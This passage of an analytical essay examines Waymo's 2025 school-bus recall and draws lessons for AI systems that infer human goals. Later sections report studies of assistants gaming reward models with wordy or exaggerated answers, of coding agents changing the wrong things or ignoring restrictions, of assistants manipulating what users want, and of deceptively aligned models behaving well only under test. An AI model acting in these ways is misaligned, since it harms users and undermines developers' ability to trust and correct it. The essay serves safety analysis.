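Earlier releases had the same courtesy features, but Waymo says the features did not cause this behaviour until the prediction method changed. Waymo doesn't say what the new method predicted, and it left the field for the cause of the defect blank. The most likely explanation is that when a bus stopped for children, the software sometimes misread it as waiting for the robotaxi to move.

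A simple model shows how this could happen without any change to the courtesy rule. Let *q* be the software's estimate of the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, *B* the weight it gives to clearing the way, and *L* the weight it gives to staying stopped. The car moves if

$$qB > L$$

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 6, the car moves when *q* is above 0.6. Suppose the old predictor never gave a *q* above 0.4 for a bus that was loading children, so the car always waited. If the new predictor gives 0.7 in one encounter out of 50, the car will pass one bus in 50.

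These numbers are invented, but if the real software worked roughly like this, the rule had always allowed a car to pass a loading school bus, and only the old predictor's low estimates had prevented it. The new predictor could still have been more accurate on average, for instance about when city buses would pull out.

Waymo's remedy prevents the software from putting courtesy ahead of staying stopped for a bus with active signals. In the model, this means raising *L* above *B*, so that no value of *q* can make the car go. This limits the car's own behaviour, so it holds however badly the software misjudges the bus driver's intentions. It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo also corrected the prediction method, which may still affect other decisions.

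### From release to recall

NHTSA opened the federal investigation, PE25013, with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. The Austin school district (Austin ISD) later sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). These two documents and the recall report give most of the timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
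|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the first driverless release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds, the first event Waymo later attributed to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the fault while analysing a rise in illegal passes |
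| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 20 November | The Austin district counts 19 illegal passes and demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run hours |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. To its credit, its own monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, which had not led to a citation. But another 38 days passed before it decided to release a fix, and 56 before every car had it. The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime.

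According to the Austin letter, five of the 19 passes came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

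On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, among other things. Waymo refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It told local media that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*).

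### Passes the recall doesn't explain

The Atlanta incident may have had a different cause. The Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a school bus, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If so, the car failed to detect the signals, and its courtesy rule may have played no part. The incident happened on 22 September, the date of the first event in the recall report. But these may be separate events, because Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped.

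In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos. He says that many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed, and that those that did stop generally weren't getting out of the bus's way when they drove on. His first point is strong, because the recall report covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping". The second is weaker, because Waymo says the software wrongly determined that the car was in the way, so the videos needn't show a car actually blocking anything.

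### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students, then passed it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

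Nothing in this account points to the fault described in the recall. The car queried the agent about whether the bus's signals were active, which concerned what was visible to its cameras and had little to do with anyone's intentions. Waymo's fix keeps a car stationary for a bus with active signals, so a wrong "No" may have prevented the fix from applying. That is an inference from the two documents. The NTSB has not explained why the car needed to send the query, what the agent could see, or whether the software still detected the stop arms when the car moved. It appears not to have named a probable cause by early December 2026.

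Remote workers can help when software is unsure, but in this case a worker's mistake allowed a correctly stopped car to break the law. Waymo could let a remote worker's answer keep a car stopped but not release it while the car's sensors detect any sign of flashing lights or a stop arm. Cars would then sometimes wait too long, for example when the software mistook a reflection for a flashing light.

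Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Half work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. Demand for their help can rise suddenly. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests for confirmation that agents took longer to answer. Questions about school buses probably also come in bunches, because buses across a city run at the same hours. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

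### Most incidents came after the fix

The Austin district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to the agency's document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

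The fix could have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. If there were 20 passes in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Outsiders can't tell whether something like this happened unless NHTSA publishes the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses the cars encountered.

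The Austin figures don't settle the question. The district knew of 16 of its 24 passes by 18 November, so NHTSA's majority must include many incidents from other places, later months or Waymo's own reports. In Austin, the rate before the district's letter was about 1.5 passes a week. Between the letter and mid-January, the district recorded five more in roughly five weeks of school. At the old rate, the chance of five or fewer would be about 24%, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

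Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the claim about citations. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and illegally passing a bus usually leads to a citation only if a camera records it or a police officer sees it.

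### What other tests could have caught

Ordinary forecast scores would probably not have revealed the original fault. A bus stays still both when it is loading children and when a robotaxi is blocking it, so a forecast that it will stay still is equally accurate in either case.

Testers rarely have a visible sign of a driver's intention, but a school bus's stop arm provides one. A driver who has put out the arm is letting children on or off, not waiting for traffic to clear. Waymo could have collected recordings of buses with their arms out and counted how often each software release classified the car as blocking the bus. That should almost never happen, so a jump in the count would have exposed the fault before any car passed a bus on the road, assuming the mistake was about the school bus and not another priority vehicle nearby.

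On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its measures of "prediction performance" and for video showing the paths its software had predicted for other road users (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The answers were due on 20 January 2026 and don't appear to be public. At least some responses are blank in the public copy of Waymo's answers to similar questions about the Santa Monica crash.

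A staged or simulated test could also have caught the fault, but only if it counted an illegal pass as a failure. Waymo's collision avoidance tests count contact with other road users, so a car that passed a bus without hitting anyone would do well. The test would also have to include enough buses. If the fault appeared in one encounter out of 50, 50 independent scenes would have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 150 would have a 95% chance.

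A more direct method would be to run the old and new releases through the same recorded bus stops and flag every case in which the new one moved off sooner. This would not require anyone to suspect the courtesy rule in advance. Road testing shortly before the release might have been little help, because the release dates from 20 August, just after the summer holidays, and cars would have met few school buses during the holidays.

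There were no crashes, so crash counts did not reveal the problem. The absence of crashes is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. Even if all 19 passes in Austin's November count carried the same risk, zero collisions would be consistent with a collision risk as high as 15% per pass, at 95% confidence.

Waymo still defended itself with its crash record, and Koopman quotes what it told an Austin television station, that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. He responds that a good record doesn't entitle a driver to ignore the law. He also compares Waymo's 24 passes with its local fleet of about 200 cars, a ratio of 12%, and puts the figure for human drivers in Austin at about 1%. He adds that about 98% of people who got a citation for passing a school bus in the first semester didn't get a second.

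The 12% exaggerates the difference because robotaxis drive more. NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as a private car. Adjusting for that would reduce the ratio to around 3%. People also break this law often: on 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus weren't Waymo's. A fair comparison would use illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had, but neither appears to have published the answer.

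A safety case could have prevented the fault if it had recorded how the courtesy rule depended on the predictor. For example, Waymo could have claimed that its cars never pull away from a stopped school bus while its signals are active, and stated that this assumes the software never mistakes a loading bus for a blocked one. An engineer who changed the predictor would then have known to recheck the claim. Waymo hasn't said whether its safety case included anything like this.

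Koopman goes further, arguing that the repeated failures amount to a collapse of Waymo's safety argument, because miles driven with old software don't show that a new version is safe. He is right about school buses, since Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and the company says its August release introduced the fault. But his conclusion is too broad for crashes in general, where outside researchers have found large reductions.

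He also argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until its cars could handle them. School districts publish their stops and times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so Waymo could have planned routes around the buses. It would have lost some morning and afternoon trips, but it could have made the change before anyone knew the cause. The change would have reduced the danger whether a car misjudged the bus driver's intentions, failed to see the lights or got a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan.

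## What carries over to other AI systems that model human goals

A robotaxi can pass a driveway safely without knowing why the driver there has stopped. An assistant that plans someone's week, or an agent that tidies up a company's servers, has to act on what a person wants, and even a correct prediction of the person's next move may not reveal that. A household robot has to predict where someone will step to keep out of her way, and also work out which cup she wants it to bring.

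### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Suppose a woman has a free hour every evening to read a book or scroll through videos, and she always scrolls. The obvious explanation is that she prefers scrolling, but she may prefer reading and make the same mistake every night. An AI assistant that assumed she prefers scrolling would line up more videos, while one that assumed she prefers reading might block the app.

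| Explanation | Value of scrolling | Value of reading | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She seeks it | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| She errs while trying to avoid it | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Scrolls whatever the values are |

All three explanations predict every evening perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives each action a value, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour π. For any planner there is an opposite one, −*p*, that treats every value as its negative, so

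$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person with the opposite goals and the opposite way of choosing therefore behaves identically. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, reversing both the goals and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to that length. The explanation with no preferences may even be simpler than the true one.

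To choose between them, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. If the woman complains every morning that she meant to read, most of her friends will reasonably believe her, but they are assuming that her words are better evidence of her wishes than her choices are.

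A robotaxi's planner doesn't need to choose between the explanations, because all three give the same forecast.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, assume some rule for how people choose. They usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the Berkeley method for predicting pedestrians. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that no realistic model of human choice will ever be completely accurate. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goals.

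A slightly wrong model of human behavior can lead to very wrong inferred goals, as the same two researchers prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. The model's discount factor sets how much less people value rewards that come later. If the assumed factor is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred goal is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same is true of small errors about how actions change the world.

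An invented case shows how this can happen. A chore takes a man 90 points of effort today and brings him 100.5 points of benefit next week. He values next week's points at 0.9 of today's, so the chore is worth 0.9 × 100.5 − 90 = 0.45 points to him, and he tends to do it. An assistant has the right figure for effort and correctly estimates the net value from how often he does the chore, but it assumes a factor of 0.91. It therefore infers a benefit of 90.45 ÷ 0.91 = 99.4 points. If a developer later corrects the factor to 0.9 but keeps the inferred benefit, the chore appears to be worth −0.5 points, and the assistant drops a chore the man wants to do. The effort and the discounted benefit are nearly equal, so an error of about 1% in the factor is enough to change the sign of the result.

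The Berkeley method uses β to measure how consistently people choose the better option. According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong value of β leaves the ranking of inferred goals unchanged, so the error is harmless when only the ranking matters. The same error would spoil a robotaxi's forecast by making the probabilities too confident or too vague.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inferred goal, but only by distorting behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

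$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here θ* is the true goal, θ̃ is the inferred one, *D* is the average difference between the assumed and real behaviour, and *c* is a constant that depends on how strongly the condition holds. Halving *D* halves the limit on the expected error. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising the value of a goal makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again.

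Researchers tested how the accuracy of an assumed model of human behavior affects inferences about people's goals. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a simple video game, and an observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from how they flew. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then blended it with near-perfect play to make models of varying accuracy. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model did, with no sudden failures.

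Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single goal fits the data best and doesn't establish when the log-concavity condition holds. These are good objections, and another limitation is that the position of a landing pad is just one number. But the two sets of results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate show that nothing guarantees accuracy across all possible goals, while Hong and colleagues show that some ordinary mistakes do little harm in small problems. This may reassure developers of a robot that has to infer which shelf someone is reaching for, but it shouldn't reassure them about an assistant that has to infer what someone wants from a career.

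Language models raise the same issue. Developers often train them on people's choices between pairs of answers, using a formula that relates those choices to the quality of the answers. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that many such methods are highly sensitive to errors in the formula. The paper's own method tolerates an error in either the formula or the reference model used in training, but not in both.

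### Scoring guesses about users

A developer can compare an assistant's guess about a user with what the user says next, as a robotaxi company compares a forecast with a recording of what happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, using a collection of 4.8 million real exchanges with chatbots. They used follow-up messages in 12,000 conversations to infer what people had wanted from earlier replies, and extracted 34,876 expectations. A language model then scored new replies from 1 to 5 on how well they met those expectations.

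GPT-4o, the best of the six models, averaged 2.72. It dates from 2024 and the others were small, so the score is weak evidence about current assistants. The method also counts only expectations that the original reply failed to meet, so it leaves out satisfied users who didn't write again. Like an average over the "interesting" scenes in driving datasets, this average isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. Some follow-ups may also express wishes that users formed only after reading the reply.

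Predicting an intention is harder than recognising it afterwards. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) compares two versions of one model against experts' labels of what users intended. The version that could read the user's next message matched the labels 88% of the time, while the version that had to predict the intention beforehand matched them 71% of the time. Like the people who labelled Toronto's pedestrians, the experts were outside observers, so neither figure measures agreement with what users would have said they wanted.

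A good score can also become uninformative once a developer trains an assistant to maximise it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how this happens with a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. The reward model may fit the collected preferences well, but training pushes the assistant towards answers unlike any in the data, for which the reward model's predictions may be poor. The assistant can end up giving repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score highly but that people dislike. Driving has a similar gap between open-loop and closed-loop results, but a robotaxi meets many of its predictor's errors by chance, whereas this kind of training rewards an assistant for giving answers that the reward model overrates.

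### Vague instructions as staged conflicts

Testers can also write the user's intention themselves, give an agent an unclear version of it, and see what the agent does. Ji, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) for 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They based the tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how far a mistake could spread.

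In one study, five coding agents, each pairing a model with a coding tool, changed the wrong thing or more than they needed to in 27% to 46% of all runs. When the agents acted, they were fully correct in 68% of runs if the instruction named the target exactly, but in only 9% if it was vaguest. They acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would be contained (65.5%). A robotaxi that took the same risks near a school as in an empty car park would be unfit for the road. The study used relatively small models and turned off the step that asks users to confirm actions, so its rates may not apply to the strongest agents or to more cautious settings.

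*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs of 48 tasks. When the instructions stated the restrictions on an agent's actions vaguely or left them out, the share of runs that finished the task fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. Part of that fall is unavoidable, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. But users do forget to mention rules. A test that counted only finished tasks would have missed the problem, just as a test that counts only collisions misses a car illegally passing a school bus.

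### Simulated users are too easy to please

Developers often test AI assistants on simulated users, which are usually language models playing customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

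The simulated customers were too cooperative. They supplied their details early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Researchers at Waymo made the same complaint about simulated drivers that always make room for a robotaxi. The gap may be larger with real customers, because the human participants were following a script and had no money of their own at stake.

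*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concludes that the simulated users are unreliable substitutes. It also warns that a simulator may imitate some populations better than others. A developer entering a new country would therefore need to check its simulated users against people there, as a robotaxi company should check its simulated drivers against local drivers in each new city. The risk extends to assistants trained on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects how well these assistants work with people.

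### Limits, usage counts and safety cases

Some protections don't depend on understanding the user. Ji and colleagues suggest that a computer's operating system could block commands that delete data or change live systems, or require outside confirmation before running them. Like Waymo's remedy for its school bus fault, such a rule works even when the software has misread someone. Confirmation offers limited protection, though. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to figures Ji and colleagues cite, and many probably don't read the requests closely.

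Limits are also harder to define for other AI systems than for autonomous vehicles. Mobileye can express a safe following distance in metres, but no similar formula defines acting against someone's interests. A rule can stop an agent from deleting a database, but not from helping a user write a resignation letter he will regret.

Counts from real use have the same weakness as California's old disengagement reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users let it work without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, so they had more reason to step in later. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that Claude Code served them worse.

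The most common reason users interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. This is a useful clue about misunderstandings, although a Claude model sorted the reasons. The count also omits misunderstandings that users didn't notice, which are much easier to overlook than a crash.

Developers have begun to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these safety cases are less effective because they depart from established practice in other safety-critical industries. Its worked example covers two hazards. One is a model helping with weapons of mass destruction. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.

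*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a way to find the claims such an argument needs. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, identifies actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, then traces how interactions between the parts of a system could lead to them. For a frontier model, those parts include filters, monitoring and the people who respond to incidents. The method suits faults like Waymo's with school buses, which arose from an interaction between two parts of the software.

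Even with a good method, a safety case for a general assistant is harder to write than one for a robotaxi. The robotaxi's case can be limited to certain streets, speeds and weather, whereas people may ask the assistant about anything from taxes to a medical emergency. Deceptive alignment also weakens evidence from tests, because a deceptive model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Engineers have little reason to suspect this of software that predicts whether a car will leave a driveway.

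California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An assistant that quietly misread what thousands of users wanted would probably not trigger a report under the California or New York law. California requires more detailed reporting from robotaxi companies, which must report even hard braking by their test vehicles.

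### When the system can ask

Unlike a robotaxi predicting what another driver will do, an AI assistant can ask its user about her goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested language models on planning problems in which a person had stated only some of her goals. The models were also given the plan she expected the system to follow, then asked for the complete list of goals. They answered without asking any questions, which isn't surprising because the prompt requested an answer. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model, got the whole list right in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of problem.

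Telling the models to ask questions first greatly improved the results on some types of problem. But another language model played the user, and it had a full list of the goals. Real users may not know all their goals, or may not think to mention them.

Whether an agent asks questions also depends on the product it runs in. Ji and colleagues found that one OpenAI model asked a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's coding tool, but only 10.5% of runs in another tool. *LHAW* (2026) describes a test that warns agents that information may be missing and gives them a tool for asking. The test can measure whether an agent asks good questions when warned, but not how often it would ask in ordinary use.

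Asking questions solves only some of these problems. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions their agents asked would have let them complete unfinished work but would not have prevented most violations of restrictions. An agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has no reason to ask about it. Answers can also be wrong, as when a remote worker told a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus that the bus had no active signals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

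Asking may also change what a person wants. If an assistant asks a user whether he would like to retire early, he may start to want something he had never considered. His "yes" then seems to confirm a guess that the assistant helped to make true. A robotaxi can also influence a waiting driver, but their encounter is over in seconds, while an assistant may influence the same person every day for years.

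Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where their choices serve their own goals badly. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because the tester would first have to know those goals.

Mistakes about goals can also take a long time to appear. A robotaxi company can check thousands of driveway forecasts in a week. But if an AI assistant manages people's savings and overestimates how much risk they will accept, its users may not discover the mistake until markets fall, perhaps years later. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. An alarm based on 1,000 checked forecasts is of little use if each forecast takes a year to check.

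### How far to trust the comparison

Robotaxi companies have had to decide what to count, how many miles make a count meaningful, and what to retest after each update. Developers of other AI systems could more easily postpone these questions. Waymo's school bus fault shows that when developers change a predictor, they should retest every rule that relies on it. The same applies when an agent gets a new model for guessing which files a user still needs.

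Sceptics can reply that driving is an unusually easy case. Drivers choose among a few manoeuvres, physics limits what they can do next, and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Testers can compare a robotaxi with a careful human driver, but people would disagree about what a careful assistant should do for someone who wants help leaving a marriage. Driving engineers also mostly check predictions of motion instead of intentions, which works because other people's movements matter more for driving than their reasons. A developer who copied this approach could build an assistant that predicts a user's every choice and still works against what she wants, for example by lining up more videos when she meant to read.

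The sceptics are right about advice and long-term goals, but their argument is weaker for agents that do specific jobs. When an agent deletes files or makes payments, a tester can state the correct result, count errors per thousand tasks and forbid some actions outright. The agent can also allow for several possibilities, as contingency planners do in driving. If a user asks an agent to "get rid of the old backups" and it isn't clear which ones she means, the agent can move the most likely ones to an archive for 30 days so she can get them back if it guessed wrong.
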